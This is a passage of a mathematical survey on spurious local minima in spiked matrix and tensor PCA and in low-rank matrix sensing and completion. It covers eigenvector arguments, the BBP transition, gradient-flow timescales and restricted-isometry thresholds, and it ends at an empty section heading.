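# Spurious local minima in spiked matrix and tensor PCA

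## The models, and what makes a local minimum bad

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a data set varies most. Spiked PCA is a model problem for studying it. The task is to recover a unit vector u in n dimensions, called the spike, from an array that combines u with Gaussian noise. Researchers choose u themselves, so they can measure how close an estimate comes, and the Gaussian noise lets them do much of the analysis by hand. The problem is well understood when the array is a matrix, which has two indices. When the array is a tensor with three or more indices, the usual approach is to descend a loss function step by step, and that function can have exponentially many local minima.

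### From covariance matrices to tensors

The matrix version comes from statistics. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, derived how the largest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix fluctuates when the data are pure noise and the numbers of samples and variables are both large. *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) traces the name "spiked covariance model" to the same article. In that model, the true covariance is the identity matrix plus a spike, which is a multiple of uuᵀ. Each data point is then a random multiple of u plus noise that spreads evenly in all directions (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). A simpler model has no data points and adds the spike directly to a symmetric random matrix. Many results hold in similar form for both models, according to *BBP Phase Transition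 for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026). Most landscape papers use the simpler one.

Montanari and Richard (2014) later introduced the tensor version in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, motivated by data with more than two indices, such as video, and by methods like topic modelling that rely on higher-order moments. They found that, with unlimited computing power, a signal of constant strength is enough to find the spike, however large n is, but every fast algorithm they analysed needed a signal that grows with n. Researchers have studied this gap since.

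Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2018), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, write the observation as

Y = λu^{⊗k} + W/√(2n).

Here u^{⊗k} is the table with k indices whose entries are products of k coordinates of u, and λ is the signal strength. The noise W starts as a table of the same shape with independent standard Gaussian entries, which is then averaged over all orderings of its indices to make it symmetric. The model is a spiked matrix when k = 2 and a spiked tensor when k ≥ 3. The observer sees only one sample of Y. For even k, u and −u produce the same table, so u can be recovered only up to sign.

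### The loss and its critical points

The maximum likelihood estimate is the unit vector σ under which the observed Y is most probable. With Gaussian noise this is the σ that maximises ⟨Y, σ^{⊗k}⟩, the sum of the entries of Y weighted by the matching entries of σ^{⊗k}. Its negative serves as the loss:

L(σ) = −λm^k − h(σ),

where m = ⟨σ, u⟩ is the correlation with the spike and h collects the noise. At any one σ, fixed before looking at the data, h is Gaussian with variance 1/(2n), which is next to nothing for large n. But a high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many directions, and somewhere among them the noise lines up. For k = 3 the deepest dip that noise alone produces has a depth of about 1.17, a constant, as a value that Montanari and Richard tabulate implies. The signal's own dip at u has depth λ. Spike and noise therefore compete on equal terms when λ is of order one.

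A critical point is a σ where the slope of the loss along the sphere is zero. Its type depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along its eigenvectors. The index is the number of negative eigenvalues. A local minimum has index zero, and a saddle has both negative and positive eigenvalues.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It always moves σ along the sphere in the direction of steepest decrease, and it stops only at critical points. Langevin dynamics adds random noise. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic Thresholds for Tensor PCA*, treat the two as one family with a parameter β, the inverse temperature, with β = 0 giving purely random motion and β = ∞ giving gradient flow.

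### Two ways for a minimum to be bad

Papers on loss landscapes use "spurious" in two senses, as Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues point out in *Passed & Spurious* (2019). A spurious minimum can be suboptimal, meaning that its loss is higher than that of the global minimum, or uninformative, meaning that it has little correlation with the spike. Often the same minima are both. *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) proves that, for a suitably regularised loss and enough observed entries, every local minimum reproduces the true matrix exactly, which rules out both kinds.

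In the spiked tensor model, a point with lower loss can be less correlated with the spike. When λ = 0 there is no spike, so the global minimum carries no information. The problem can also occur when there is a spike. For k = 3, formulas from *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA* (Jagannath, Lopatto and Miolane, 2018) give a range of λ, from about 0.816 to 0.853, in which a local minimum is well correlated with the spike but the global minimum is not. At λ = 0.84, for example, the local minimum has correlation 0.79 and a loss of about −1.165, while the global minimum has correlation near zero and a loss of about −1.172. An optimiser that found the global minimum would therefore recover the spike less well than one that got stuck in the local minimum.

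Above 0.853, the informative minimum becomes the global one. The minima near correlation zero are then both suboptimal and uninformative, so the ambiguity matters less, but it remains. *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues, 2018) describes variants of the model in which a band of local minima surrounds the informative global one. All but the deepest are suboptimal, but none is a failure if the goal is to recover the spike. For recovery, the bad minima are therefore the uninformative ones, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use "spurious" in that sense.

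### Where a random start lands

With no information about u, a natural choice is to start descent from a point drawn uniformly from the sphere. Its squared coordinates add up to one and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/n. This holds in any coordinate system, including one whose first axis is u, so the correlation with the spike is typically of order n^{−1/2}. Its distribution is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/n, an approximation that *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) uses for the coordinates of a random direction. With n = 10,000, a typical start has correlation about 0.01 in absolute value, and the chance of one above 0.1 is below 10^{−22}. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies in a thin belt around the equator, where the correlation is zero.

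The signal is weak there, and how weak depends on k. In the direction of the spike, the signal term has a slope of about kλm^{k−1}, and the noise has a random slope of size √(k/(2n)). Suppose n = 10,000, λ = 1 and m = 0.01. For the matrix (k = 2), the signal's slope is 0.02 and the noise's is about 0.01, and the two stay comparable as n grows. For k = 3, the signal's slope is 0.0003 and the noise's is about 0.012, some forty times larger, and this ratio grows with n. For k ≥ 3, the curvature of the signal term also vanishes at correlation zero, so Ben Arous and colleagues describe the equator as a large flat region of the noise-free objective.

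### The random matrix behind the counts

Telling minima from saddles requires the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which is a random matrix here. Its building block is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), which consists of symmetric n × n matrices with independent Gaussian entries, of variance 1/n off the diagonal and 2/n on it. As n grows, the histogram of the eigenvalues approaches a semicircle, with density √(4 − x²)/(2π) between −2 and 2. Bonnaire and colleagues derive this by treating the eigenvalues as particles that repel one another while a bowl-shaped potential pulls them towards zero. The semicircle is the arrangement in which the two forces balance. The probability of a visibly different histogram falls like e^{−cn²} for some constant c. A single eigenvalue is much more likely to stray beyond the edge, with a probability of order e^{−cn}. Because the number of critical points is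 also exponential in n, these single-eigenvalue deviations matter when counting minima.

Ben Arous and colleagues show that at a point with loss L and correlation m, for large n, the Hessian of the loss is distributed as

√(k(k−1)/2)·GOE − kL·I − k(k−1)λm^{k−2}(1−m²)·vvᵀ,

where I is the identity and v is the unit direction along the sphere towards the spike. The first term is a semicircle centred at zero, with as many downward directions as upward ones. The second slides the semicircle upwards as the loss falls. For k = 3 its lower edge passes zero at L = −1.155. A critical point with a higher loss has a large number of downward directions, and in pure noise all but an exponentially rare local minimum lies in the narrow range between −1.155 and the floor at −1.172.

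Only the third term contains the spike directly, and it adds negative curvature along a single direction. If the term is strong enough, it pulls one eigenvalue out of the semicircle (the BBP transition), which can turn a minimum into a saddle with a descent direction towards the spike. At correlation zero, the term equals 2λ for the matrix and vanishes for every k ≥ 3. For the spiked tensor, a minimum exactly on the equator therefore stays a minimum at any finite λ.

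### Two thresholds and several scales

Weak recovery means finding a vector whose correlation with the spike stays above some positive constant as n grows, and strong recovery means finding one whose correlation tends to one. The statistical threshold is the signal strength above which weak recovery is possible with unlimited computing time. It stays constant as n grows. For k = 3 it is 0.853, the signal strength at which the informative minimum becomes global. Jagannath and colleagues proved that, above the threshold, no estimator achieves a higher correlation than maximum likelihood. They also proved that this correlation jumps at the threshold, to about 0.80 for k = 3, whereas in the matrix case it rises continuously from zero.

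The algorithmic threshold is the signal strength above which known polynomial-time methods succeed. It is of order n^{(k−2)/4}, and Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, restate the standing conjecture that no polynomial-time method works below it. For matrices the exponent is zero, and the gap between the statistical and algorithmic thresholds closes. For tensors with n = 10,000, ignoring constants, n^{(k−2)/4} is 10 for k = 3 and 100 for k = 4, while the statistical thresholds are 0.85 and 0.99. Maximising a general polynomial of degree three or more over the sphere is NP-hard, but that is a result about worst-case tensors and does not show that random ones are hard.

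Authors scale the noise differently, so the same value of λ can describe different problems in two papers. The table converts the common conventions to the λ defined above and, as a check, gives the statistical threshold for k = 3 in each.

| Source | Signal parameter | In terms of λ | Threshold, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues, *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* | λ | λ | 0.853 |
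| Jagannath and colleagues; Das and Schramm; Ben Arous and colleagues, *Algorithmic Thresholds for Tensor PCA* | λ | √2·λ | 1.207 |
| Montanari and Richard | β | √(2k)·λ | 2.09 |
| Ros and colleagues, signal and noise of equal order | r | kλ | 2.56 |
| Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, tensor part alone | Δ_k (noise variance) | 1/(2kλ²) | 0.229 |

For the spiked matrix, random matrix papers usually write θ for the strength of the spike against a GOE matrix, and θ = 2λ.

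### The question

Montanari and Richard guessed in 2014 that the many local optima created by the noise would stop local algorithms from reaching the spike unless they started close enough to it. By the same reasoning, descent should work once the signal has removed the bad minima. But in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues object that in practice gradient descent finds good minima far outside the conditions where anyone has proved that no bad ones exist. The bad minima may have such small basins of attraction that a random start almost never falls into one. Even without bad minima, descent may wander for a very long time on the equator, where a random start begins. For the spiked tensor, Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the weak signal on the equator rather than to the complexity of the landscape. This leaves open whether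 descent succeeds because bad minima are absent or for some other reason.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and each has limits. Exact algebra can list every critical point, but it works for few problems besides the matrix one. Counts of critical points show where the minima lie and how many there are, but not whether descent ever visits them. Dynamical equations describe gradient flow in the limit of infinite n, though physicists derived some of the key results from them without full proof. Convergence proofs guarantee success from a random start, but often only for signals stronger than descent seems to need. Simulations test all of this at sizes a computer can handle, where slow trends in n are easy to misread. Observations of neural networks cover the systems that prompted much of the interest, but these systems have no planted spike, and nobody can list their minima.

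## Exact algebra for the spiked matrix

When k = 2, linear algebra lists every critical point of the loss, so nobody has to estimate how many minima there are. Random matrix papers write the observation as

Y = θuuᵀ + W,

where W is a GOE matrix and θ = 2λ. This Y is twice the one defined earlier, and the loss, unchanged in value, becomes L(σ) = −½σᵀYσ. Let μ₁ > μ₂ > … > μₙ be the eigenvalues of Y and v₁, …, vₙ the matching unit eigenvectors. With Gaussian noise, two eigenvalues coincide with probability zero.

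### Every critical point is an eigenvector

The ordinary gradient of the loss is −Yσ. On the sphere, only its component perpendicular to σ, −(Yσ − (σᵀYσ)σ), matters. This component vanishes exactly when Yσ is a multiple of σ, meaning σ is an eigenvector of Y. The loss therefore has 2n critical points on the sphere, ±v₁ to ±vₙ, and its value at ±vᵢ is −μᵢ/2.

To find the type of vᵢ, move from it towards another eigenvector vⱼ along the great circle σ = cos φ·vᵢ + sin φ·vⱼ. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and Y only stretches each of them, so the cross terms drop out:

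L = −½μᵢ + ½(μᵢ − μⱼ) sin²φ.

The Hessian at vᵢ has n − 1 eigenvalues, μᵢ − μⱼ for each j ≠ i, which are the curvatures in the directions vⱼ. One of them is negative for each eigenvalue of Y larger than μᵢ, so v₁ has index 0, v₂ has index 1, and so on down to vₙ with index n − 1. Bonnaire and colleagues count two minima, two maxima and 2n − 4 saddles in total. The formula also shows that the loss falls all the way along the quarter circle from any saddle to v₁.

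This argument does not depend on the noise or the value of θ. It holds for any symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues, so there are no suboptimal local minima at any signal strength, including zero. The two minima v₁ and −v₁ have the same loss.

### Where the minimum lies

A loss without suboptimal minima can still have an uninformative one. Whether v₁ has anything to do with the spike depends on θ, and a short calculation finds the threshold. Suppose Y has an eigenvalue ρ above 2, outside the semicircle, with unit eigenvector v. The equation Yv = ρv rearranges to v = θ⟨u,v⟩(ρI − W)⁻¹u. Taking the inner product with u and cancelling ⟨u,v⟩ leaves

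1/θ = uᵀ(ρI − W)⁻¹u.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 1/(ρ − w) over the eigenvalues w of the noise, and the weights are the squared correlations between u and the noise eigenvectors. The GOE has no preferred direction, so for large n the weights spread evenly and the average tends to

G(ρ) = (ρ − √(ρ² − 4))/2.

This function falls from 1 at the edge, ρ = 2, towards 0 as ρ grows, so G(ρ) = 1/θ has a solution beyond the edge only if θ > 1. The solution is ρ = θ + 1/θ. Because v has length one, the squared correlation is then −1/(θ²G′(ρ)) = 1 − 1/θ².

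Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) prove these limits for a wide class of noise matrices in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*. They also prove what the rearrangement leaves open, that for θ below 1 the top eigenvalue stays at the edge and the correlation of v₁ with the spike tends to zero.

At θ = 2 the top eigenvalue is 2.5 and the squared correlation is 0.75, so the minimum lies 30 degrees away from the spike. Its loss is −1.25, while the loss at the spike is only about −1, because v₁ also fits some of the noise. At θ = 0.8 the top eigenvalue is 2 and the lowest loss is −1, while the spike has a loss of about −0.4. (The expression θ + 1/θ equals 2.05 at θ = 0.8, but no eigenvalue lies there, because 2.05 solves G(ρ) = 0.8 rather than G(ρ) = 1.25.) The only minima are v₁ and −v₁, and both are uninformative, so even a perfect optimiser would recover no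 information about u from this matrix. The landscape has the same two minima and the same ladder of saddles as at θ = 2, so counting minima would not detect the transition.

The saddles correlate only weakly with the spike, whether θ is above or below 1. Noiry (2019), in *Spectral Measures of Spiked Random Matrices*, derives the average squared correlation with the spike for eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie near x, inside the semicircle. For large n it is 1/(θ² + 1 − θx), divided by n. At θ = 2 this rises from 1/(9n) at the bottom of the semicircle to 1/n at the top. At θ = 0.8 it approaches 25/n near the upper edge. For n = 10,000, this gives a correlation of about 0.05, which is better than the 0.01 of a random start but vanishes as n grows.

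### The BBP transition

The transition is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who studied the spiked covariance model with complex data, rather than the additive model, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). They proved that, with γ² samples per variable and γ at least 1, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if the variance along the spike is more than 1 + 1/γ times the variance in any other direction. This factor is 2 when there are as many samples as variables. With M samples, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates by about M^{−2/3} below the threshold and by about M^{−1/2} above it. *The largest eigenvalue of rank one deformation of large Wigner matrices* treats the additive model and extends the fluctuation results to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

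Baik and his co-authors wrote that the critical value came out of the details of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet, apart from a heuristic borrowed from a percolation model. Bonnaire and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for the additive model. Start with the pure signal θuuᵀ, whose only non-zero eigenvalue is θ, and add the noise gradually, with its total variance t/n growing from 0 to 1/n. The other eigenvalues spread out into a semicircle with its edge at 2√t. They also repel the signal's eigenvalue, which moves outwards to θ + t/θ. The edge reaches it at t = θ². For θ = 2 that would require t = 4, but the noise stops growing at t = 1, when the eigenvalue is at 2.5 and the edge is at 2. For θ = 0.8 the edge reaches the eigenvalue at t = 0.64, and from then on the signal's eigenvector mixes with those of the noise.

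At finite n the transition is gradual. Bao, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Eigenvector distribution of random matrices under critical finite-rank deformations*, study the window in which θ differs from 1 by a multiple of n^{−1/3}. In this window the top eigenvalues lie within about n^{−2/3} of the edge, and the squared correlation is random, of order n^{−1/3}. For n = 10,000, n^{−1/3} is about 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, so a simulation of that size at θ = 1 can look like partial recovery.

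### Benign but not always fast

The absence of bad minima guarantees little about speed, because descent slows near a saddle where the loss is nearly flat. The strict saddle condition excludes only completely flat saddles. *Escaping From Saddle Points (2015)* defines a function as strict saddle if the Hessian is positive definite at every local minimum and has a negative eigenvalue at every other critical point. The spiked matrix satisfies this condition at every θ, since the curvatures μᵢ − μⱼ are never exactly zero. Bodin and Macris (2021) point out in *Rank-one matrix estimation* that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough step, therefore converges to ±v₁ almost surely.

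A bound on the running time requires negative curvature that is bounded away from zero. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, states this condition with three constants. At every point, the gradient has length at least α, or the Hessian has an eigenvalue below −β, or a local minimum lies within distance γ. Stochastic gradient descent then reaches a minimum in time polynomial in the dimension and in 1/α, 1/β and 1/γ. Ma warns that some functions have only global minima and still cannot be optimised efficiently, so the absence of spurious local minima is not enough without the saddle condition. For the spiked matrix, the critical constant is β, because the only downward direction at v₂ has curvature −(μ₁ − μ₂), and the gap μ₁ − μ₂ behaves very differently on the two sides of the transition.

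Gradient flow on this loss has an exact solution. The component of σ along vᵢ is its starting value times e^{μᵢt}, followed by a common rescaling that keeps σ on the sphere. A random start gives every eigenvector a squared component of about 1/n. Above the transition, the squared component along v₁ grows like e^{2μ₁t}/n, while all the others together, before rescaling, amount to about e^{4t}/(10t^{3/2}). The first overtakes the second after a time of order

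ln n / (μ₁ − 2), with μ₁ − 2 = (θ − 1)²/θ.

Bonnaire and colleagues describe the time before this as a search phase. The flow first approaches uninformative saddles near the edge of the semicircle, with a loss close to −1, and then leaves along a direction correlated with the spike. The logarithm grows slowly, but the denominator shrinks quickly near the threshold, where halving the distance to θ = 1 makes the search about four times as long.

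Below the transition, the eigenvalue of v₁ lies at the edge of the spectrum, where neighbouring eigenvalues are about n^{−2/3} apart. Distinguishing v₁ from v₂ takes a time of about one over that gap. Fyodorov, Perret and Schehr (2015) work this out for pure noise, θ = 0, starting from equal components along all eigenvectors, in *Large time zero temperature dynamics of the spherical p=2-spin glass model*. They find a crossover at a time of order n^{2/3}, and numerical evaluation of their exact formula for n between 50 and 400 agrees with it. The table compares the two regimes. The middle column gives the time at which v₁ holds half of the squared length, from the equation above with θ = 2 and a typical start. The right-hand column gives n^{2/3} without its constant.

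| n | Time at θ = 2 | Time scale below the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.3 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 12.3 | 215,000 |

Even the slow case takes only polynomial time, and the loss gets close to its minimum quickly. Before the crossover, the loss exceeds its minimum by about 3/(8t) for any n, so it comes within 0.01 of the minimum by t ≈ 38. Finding the exact minimiser takes much longer because many directions are almost as good. Below the transition, finding it would not help recover the spike, since the minimiser is uninformative.

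Bodin and Macris proved a formula for the correlation with the spike at all times, for starts where that correlation does not shrink with n. Above the transition, the correlation approaches √(1 − 1/θ²) exponentially fast. Below it, the correlation decays to zero like t^{−3/4}. For some starts above the transition, the correlation rises past its limit and then drops back, because descent minimises the loss and the point of lowest loss also fits noise. They suggest stopping early in such cases. For a start on the equator, their formula gives zero correlation at all times, because leaving the equator takes a time of order ln n, which is infinite in the limit they take.

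### The same landscape without the sphere

Machine learning problems rarely come with a constraint to unit length. The more usual form is to approximate Y by xxᵀ, with x any vector, and to minimise

f(x) = ¼‖Y − xxᵀ‖²,

where the norm is the sum of squared entries. The gradient is (‖x‖²I − Y)x, so a critical point is either the origin or an eigenvector whose squared length equals its eigenvalue, x = ±√μᵢ·vᵢ. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization (2018)* carries out this calculation for matrices without negative eigenvalues. The spiked matrix has about n/2 negative ones. No squared length can be negative, so those eigenvectors drop out, and about n critical points remain in place of 2n.

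The Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − Y. At ±√μᵢ·vᵢ it has positive curvature 2μᵢ along vᵢ and curvature μᵢ − μⱼ along each other vⱼ, exactly as on the sphere. So only ±√μ₁·v₁ are minima, and every other non-zero critical point is a strict saddle. At the origin the Hessian is −Y, which has a direction of negative curvature for every positive eigenvalue of Y, about n/2 in all. The steepest has curvature −2.5 at θ = 2, so the origin is also a strict saddle and is easy to escape.

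Without the constraint, the minimiser points in the same direction as before, so it is still uninformative below θ = 1. Its squared length is 2.5 at θ = 2 and 2 at θ = 0.8, so it overestimates the signal in both cases, and in the second by a factor of 2.5. Gradient descent still slows as the gap closes. The review proves that its error near the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per step, and this factor approaches 1 as (μ₁ − μ₂)/μ₁ approaches zero. The structure also extends to several spikes. According to *From Symmetry to Geometry (2020)*, the critical points for rank-r approximations correspond to subsets of the eigenvectors, and any choice other than the r leading ones gives a saddle.

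### Why the argument stops at matrices

All of this depends on the critical points of the loss being eigenvectors of Y. They no longer are if some entries of Y are missing, and proofs for that case need other tools. With a third index, a critical point of the tensor loss must satisfy Y(σ, σ, ·) = cσ, where the left-hand side is the vector obtained by summing Y against σ over two of its indices. This equation is not linear, so its solutions need not be perpendicular and there can be far more than 2n of them. Fyodorov and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to more than two indices, where there are exponentially many minima.

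For a matrix, the Hessian at a critical point vᵢ is μᵢI − Y, restricted to directions tangent to the sphere, so the single matrix Y determines the curvatures at every critical point. For a tensor, the Hessian at σ depends on the matrix Y(σ, ·, ·), which varies with σ.

Even critical points that happen to be perpendicular behave differently when k = 3 than they do for a matrix. If a and b are two such points, with losses −A and −B, the cross terms vanish again on the great circle between them, and the loss there is −A cos³φ − B sin³φ. Its curvature at a is 3A, whatever B is. With A = 1 and B = 2, the loss rises from −1 to about −0.89 before it falls to −2. For a matrix with the same two losses, the curvature at a would be −2, and the loss would fall from the start. A deeper critical point elsewhere on the sphere therefore turns a shallower one into a saddle when k = 2, but when k = 3 the shallower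 one can be a local minimum.

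## Proofs for low-rank matrix problems with missing data or constraints

The eigenvector argument needs every entry of Y, but many applications supply only some of them. A film recommender, for example, has only a few ratings from each customer and must fill in the rest of the table by assuming that the table has low rank, meaning that it is a sum of a few terms like uuᵀ. Nobody can list the critical points of the resulting loss. In 2016 two groups proved, without such a list, that every point other than the truth has either a non-zero slope or a direction of negative curvature, so it cannot be a local minimum.

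### Restricted isometry

The general form of the problem is called matrix sensing. The observer knows N matrices A₁, …, A_N and receives the numbers ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩, which are sums of the entries of an unknown matrix M weighted by the entries of Aᵢ. Suppose first that M = uuᵀ and that the measurements contain no noise. Descent then minimises

f(x) = Q(xxᵀ − uuᵀ), where Q(E) = (1/N) Σᵢ⟨Aᵢ, E⟩².

When M has rank r, an n × r matrix replaces the vector x. The true matrix has zero loss, so a spurious local minimum here is a suboptimal one.

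Recovery is possible only if the measurements can tell low-rank matrices apart. The restricted isometry constant δ expresses how well they do so. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ Q(E) ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

holds for every matrix E of rank at most 2r, the highest rank that a difference between two candidates can have. If δ = 0, the loss is the same as with full observation. If δ is close to 1, the measurements barely register some low-rank differences. When the Aᵢ have independent Gaussian entries, a number of measurements of order nr/δ² is enough, and a symmetric matrix of rank r has about nr free parameters, so this is close to the minimum.

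Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, proved that every local minimum equals the true matrix if δ < 1/5. With Gaussian measurement noise of standard deviation s and δ < 1/10, they proved that every local minimum lies within 20s√(ln n/N) of the true matrix. They ran gradient descent on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 1 to 20. Recovery began at about 2nr measurements, and random initialization worked as well as initialization from the leading eigenvectors.

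### Testing the direction towards the truth

Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, reduced the proof to a test along a single direction. Take a critical point x, choose the sign of u so that ⟨x, u⟩ is not negative, and let Δ = x − u. Write E = xxᵀ − uuᵀ for the error and D = ΔΔᵀ. Substituting u = x − Δ gives xΔᵀ + Δxᵀ = E + D, so moving from x by tΔ changes the error to

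E + t(E + D) + t²D.

The loss is Q of this expression. Its slope at t = 0 must vanish, which fixes the cross term between E and D in Q at −Q(E). Inserting that value into the second derivative leaves

curvature along Δ = 2[Q(D) − 3Q(E)].

A general inequality for such matrices, ‖D‖² ≤ 2‖E‖², and the definition of δ then bound the curvature from above by

2[2(1 + δ) − 3(1 − δ)]‖E‖² = −2(1 − 5δ)‖E‖².

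For δ < 1/5 this bound is negative unless E = 0, so x is either the truth or a saddle. The bound also quantifies how negative the curvature is, so the strict saddle condition holds and gradient descent with added noise runs in polynomial time. The same argument works at higher rank if we first rotate the truth to match the candidate as closely as possible.

### When the data are single entries

In matrix completion, each measurement reveals one entry of M. Restricted isometry then fails for every δ < 1, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank one, but all its measurements are zero. The proofs therefore assume that the true matrix is incoherent, meaning that none of its rows is much larger than the others. They also add a penalty to the loss that keeps the rows of the candidate small, since the measurements are reliable only for matrices that are not concentrated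 in a few entries.

*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* gives a proof for the fully observed rank-one case that survives the loss of entries, because it uses only sums over entries:

1. The slope in the direction of x itself vanishes, which gives ⟨x, u⟩² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature in the direction of u is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, u⟩² ≥ 1 and hence ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3.
3. The slope in the direction of u vanishes, which gives ⟨x, u⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. By the previous steps ⟨x, u⟩ is not zero, so ‖x‖ = 1 and x = ±u.

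A random sample of the entries estimates each of these sums with a small error, so the conclusion holds approximately when only some entries are observed. A more careful argument shows that it holds exactly. Ge and colleagues later showed that a random fraction of order (ln n)/n of the entries is enough when the rank is fixed and the true matrix is well-conditioned and incoherent. They extended the result to asymmetric matrices and to robust PCA, in which a small share of the entries is arbitrarily corrupted.

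The random choice of observed entries matters. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs fixed patterns of observed entries for which the loss has at least 2^{n−2r} − 1 classes of spurious minima. The construction starts from a matrix that the observed entries do not determine, so the loss has exponentially many global minima. After a tiny change to the matrix, the true solution is essentially the only global minimum, but all the others remain as strict local minima with slightly positive loss.

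### The boundary at one half

The bound of 1/5 is an artifact of its proof. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, showed that the exact threshold is 1/2 when the ground truth has rank one. For a fixed ground truth and candidate bad point, they computed the smallest δ at which some set of measurements makes that point a critical point without negative curvature. This search over measurements is a convex problem, so it can be solved. The threshold is the smallest such δ over all bad points.

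An example with n = 2 shows how the trap forms. Let the truth be u = (1, 0), and take measurements for which the loss is

f(x₁, x₂) = a² + b² + 2δab + 2(1 + δ)x₁²x₂², with a = x₁² − 1 and b = x₂².

The restricted isometry constant of these measurements is δ. The gradient is zero at (0, √δ), which is perpendicular to the true vector and has loss 1 − δ². The curvature there is 8δ along x₂ and 4(2δ − 1)(1 + δ) along x₁, the direction towards the true vector. The curvature along x₁ is negative when δ < 1/2, so the point is a saddle, and positive when δ > 1/2, so the point is a local minimum. At δ = 1/2 this curvature is zero, and the loss decreases from the point only along a curved path and only at fourth order.

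*How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018) had already given an example at δ = 1/2 with the same ground truth and a spurious local minimum at (0, 1/√2), which matches this formula. Stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian random starts failed on this example in 12.1% of 100,000 trials.

The boundary applies to guarantees for all measurements with a given δ. No bad local minima exist below it. Above it, some measurements produce them, but a particular problem may have none, or may have some that descent rarely reaches. Zhang and colleagues note that local search often still succeeds 100% of the time above the boundary. They also proved that, for any δ below 1, a method that never increases the loss recovers a rank-one truth if its starting loss is below (1 − δ)² times the loss at the origin. At δ = 0.9 this threshold is 1% of the loss at the origin, and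 starting from the leading eigenvector can often get below it. Computing δ for given measurements is NP-hard in general, so a user can seldom check which side of the boundary a problem is on.

### Searching at a higher rank

Users seldom know the true rank r* and often choose a larger search rank r to be safe. Many also believe that the extra freedom removes bad minima. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, show that this belief is only partly right. The matrix LASSO fits the measurements by least squares and adds a penalty that favours low rank. Its nonconvex version applies the penalty to the two factors of the matrix. McRae and Zhang proved that the landscape is benign if

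δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)),

where δ now covers all matrices of rank up to r + r*. The limit is 1/2 at the true rank, 2/3 at four times the true rank and 3/4 at nine times. But δ can also grow with r, because the condition covers more matrices. Whether extra rank helps depends on which of the two grows faster.

McRae and Zhang constructed measurements for which δ grows too fast. These measurements are nearly zero on one matrix G, which combines the truth with another matrix of higher rank. At the true rank, a candidate's error can align with only part of G, so δ stays below 1/2 and the landscape is benign. At a higher search rank, the error can align with all of G, and a spurious minimum perpendicular to the truth appears.

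The effect also occurs with ordinary Gaussian measurements, though here the evidence comes from simulations. McRae and Zhang took 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2 with 475 measurements and averaged over 50 draws. The optimiser recovered the truth at search rank 2, got stuck in spurious minima at slightly larger ranks and succeeded again at still larger ones. Success at the largest ranks is expected, because once the search rank reaches 50, the smaller side of the matrix, it no longer restricts the solution and the loss has no spurious minima. An earlier theorem that McRae and Zhang cite guarantees a benign landscape after a small random perturbation of the loss once r exceeds about √(2N), or roughly 30 for 475 measurements. Nobody has yet explained why the optimiser fails at the ranks in between.

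In *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, McRae (2026) assumes that the truth and all the Aᵢ are positive semidefinite. He proved that, for a well-conditioned truth and Gaussian measurements of rank one, a search rank of at most order r* ln n makes the landscape benign with about nr* measurements, the smallest order possible for any method. For a rank-one truth without extra search rank, the best proof needs about n ln n measurements. In simulations with n = 50, searching at rank 3 recovered a rank-one truth in all 100 trials, including some problems on which ranks 1 and 2 failed.

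The two results are compatible because positive semidefinite measurements prevent cancellation. A high-rank excess in the candidate contributes a non-negative amount to every measurement, so it shows up in the measurements whatever its rank. With general Gaussian measurements, the contributions can have either sign and can cancel.

Descent may still succeed when the landscape has spurious local minima. McRae and Zhang point to proofs for descent from a very small random start, stopped after a tuned number of steps. These proofs need restricted isometry only at ranks near the true rank, even when the search rank is much larger. This method may avoid spurious minima elsewhere in the landscape. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (2026) reports a widespread belief that bad critical points exist in practice but that local optimisation still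 reaches the global minimum, though without any guarantee.

### Nonnegative spikes

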